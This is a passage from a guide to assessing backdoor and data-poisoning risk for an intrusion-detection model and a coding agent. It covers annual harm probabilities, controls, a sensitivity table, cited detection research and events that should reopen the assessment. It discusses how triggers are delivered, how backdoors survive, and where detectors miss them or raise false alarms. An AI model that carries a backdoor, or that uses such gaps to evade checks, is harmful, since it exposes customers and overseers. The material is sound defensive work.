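The combined chance is 1.27 per cent a year, with a range of 0.015 to 13 per cent. The impact is very high, because an attacker who stole a programmer's passwords could put malicious code into products that customers install.

The software company moves the agent to an isolated machine with no stored passwords and allows it to connect only to approved addresses. A person must approve any change to shared code. These measures lower the chance that a payload does serious harm from 0.75 to 0.2. They also limit the damage in the remaining cases, since the agent can now reach only the project it is working on. Before each session, software checks the model and its template against the signed build record. This reduces the chance that the backdoor survives in the third scenario from 0.9 to 0.3. Some chance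 remains because the thief may be able to alter the build record too.

The residual risk is 0.27 per cent a year, and the head of engineering accepts it. Neither company has much margin. If every access figure were too low by a factor of three, the residual risks would be 0.60 per cent for the detector and 0.81 per cent for the agent, both above the limit.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows both systems as they were before the new controls, when their chances of harm were 0.86 and 1.27 per cent. Each row changes one assumption from a less safe setting to a safer one and keeps the others fixed. The ranks compare how much of the risk each change removes.

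| Assumption (less safe → safer) | Detector, chance of harm in a year | Agent, chance of harm in a year | Does the safer setting meet the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can → cannot write to the training data | 0.86% → 0.32% (3rd) | 1.27% → 0.60% (4th) | Detector only |
| Base model has only a signature → a verified lineage | No base model (6th) | 1.27% → 1.17% (6th) | No |
| Attacker can → cannot deliver the trigger | 0.86% → 0% (1st) | 1.27% → 0.09% (1st) | Both |
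| Attack success is 95% → 60% | 1.02% → 0.65% (5th) | 1.51% → 0.95% (5th) | Neither |
| Backdoor test does not cover → covers this type | 0.86% → 0.17% (2nd) | 1.27% → 0.48% (3rd) | Both, the agent only just |
| Output has broad → narrow powers | 0.86% → 0.35% (4th) | 1.27% → 0.34% (2nd) | Both |

Four of the safer settings need explanation:

- "Cannot write" removes the gang's traffic or the vendor's records, but leaves the bribed analyst and the thief.
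- Verified lineage halves the access figure for the base model, because an auditor could rule out a tampered training run but not a poisoned web page.
- An agent whose attacker cannot deliver the trigger keeps a delivery figure of 0.05, since a date or an ordinary phrase could still set off the backdoor.
- A test that covers the type catches 90 per cent of backdoors planted through training and none of those in a replaced file.

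Delivery of the trigger comes first for both systems, but neither company can do much about it. A detector has to inspect traffic from intruders, and that traffic can carry the trigger. The software company could stop the agent from reading outside code and web pages, but this would prevent much of the agent's work.

Test coverage, the second-placed assumption for the detector, is hard to establish because the attacker chooses the type of backdoor. Høyheim and colleagues' test needs traffic that already contains the trigger, and an analyst who can tell a backdoor from a harmless quirk. For agents, *Malice in Agentland* tried a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97 per cent of harmless airline tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The researchers blamed these false alarms on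 a mismatch between the tasks and the examples of normal behaviour used to set the detector's thresholds. Coverage is more realistic for the thief's edit, because leading AI agents can find it, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

Of the assumptions a company can settle for itself, write access to the training data therefore matters most for the detector, and permissions matter most for the agent.

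### Why the order differs

The difference depends on how much of the risk comes through one route. Suppose a route carries a share *q* of the total. Closing it removes about *q* of the risk. A control that multiplies damage by *k* on every route removes 1 − *k*, so closing the route does more only if

*q* > 1 − *k*.

The gang's traffic accounts for 62.5 per cent of the detector's risk, and narrowing the detector's powers removes 60 per cent. The two figures are close enough that the retailer should treat them as equal. The purchased records account for 53 per cent of the agent's risk, and narrowing its permissions removes 73 per cent. The first figure is lower than the detector's because the agent's risk is spread over more routes, and the second is higher because the agent's permissions were so broad at the start that restricting them removed more risk.

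Verified lineage ranks low under the same formula because the base model carries only 17 per cent of the agent's risk. Verification removes half of that, and even perfect verification would remove only the 17 per cent. This ranking applies to a model that already has a valid signature. If the software company had downloaded an unsigned copy from a stranger, its access figure for the base model might be 0.10 instead of 0.02, and the total risk would be 2.1 per cent. Replacing an unknown copy with a signed original removes far more risk than verifying the lineage of a signed model.

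Attack success ranks fifth for both systems because even the lower rate is dangerous. The rate would matter even less if the attacker could try repeatedly, since three independent attempts at 60 per cent each would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Other starting numbers

Multiplying all the access figures by the same factor changes the decisions but not the order. If the figures were a third as large, the detector's risk would be 0.29 per cent and the agent's 0.43 per cent, so both systems would meet the limit without new controls. If they were three times as large, the risks would be 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. Preventing delivery would then be the only single change that brought either system below the limit, and in practice both companies would have to combine several controls.

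Changing one route's share of the risk can change the ranking. Suppose the outside firm of analysts had poor security, and the access figure for false labels rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The gang's traffic would then account for only about 30 per cent of the detector's risk. Write access would fall from third to fifth, behind the detector's powers and the attack success rate. The retailer would do better to have a second person check labels than to exclude outside traffic.

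For the agent, narrowing the permissions removes more risk than dropping the purchased records unless the vendor's access figure rises from 0.04 to more than about 0.10. A software company that had caught the vendor lying about its freelancers might reasonably choose a figure that high.

Limiting what a system can do is the safer choice when a company is unsure of its figures, because it removes the same share of the risk whichever route the attacker takes.

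### When to reopen the assessment

An assessment goes out of date when an event changes one of the figures in the chain or the impact rating.

| Event | System | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, or a new version of the same one | Agent | Provenance grade, access, survival of fine-tuning |
| New data supplier or labelling firm | Both | Access, and how much of the data it controls |
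| New source of traffic, such as a partner's network or guest wireless | Detector | Access and implantation |
| New tool, password or outbound connection for the agent | Agent | Damage and impact |
| New conversion step or compression tool | Agent | Provenance grade and survival, with tests on the converted copy |
| "Benign" traffic skips another check, or the retailer drops its other security software | Detector | Damage |
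| Stolen credentials, or the departure of someone who could replace the model | Both | Access, and whether the files in service match the build record |
| Somebody finds a trigger or publishes a new attack that fits the system | Both | Every term that it affects, and past inputs that may contain the trigger |

Small changes to the agent's permissions are easy to miss, but a programmer who gives it one password to fix an urgent fault may undo most of the benefit of the isolated machine. The software company should therefore require approval for new permissions from the head of engineering, who accepted the risk on the basis of the old ones.

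Monthly retraining is too frequent for a full reassessment each time. The retailer can check each month whether the traffic sources, labelling rules and training code have changed, and reopen the assessment only if one has. If the detector turns out to have a backdoor, the retailer should retrain it on data from before the poisoning began and delete the affected examples from the stored data. Repairing the existing network is less reliable. When Spelter and colleagues removed suspect neurons and retrained on clean data, the attack success rate usually fell to between 1 and 3 per cent, but in one case it remained at 26 per cent.
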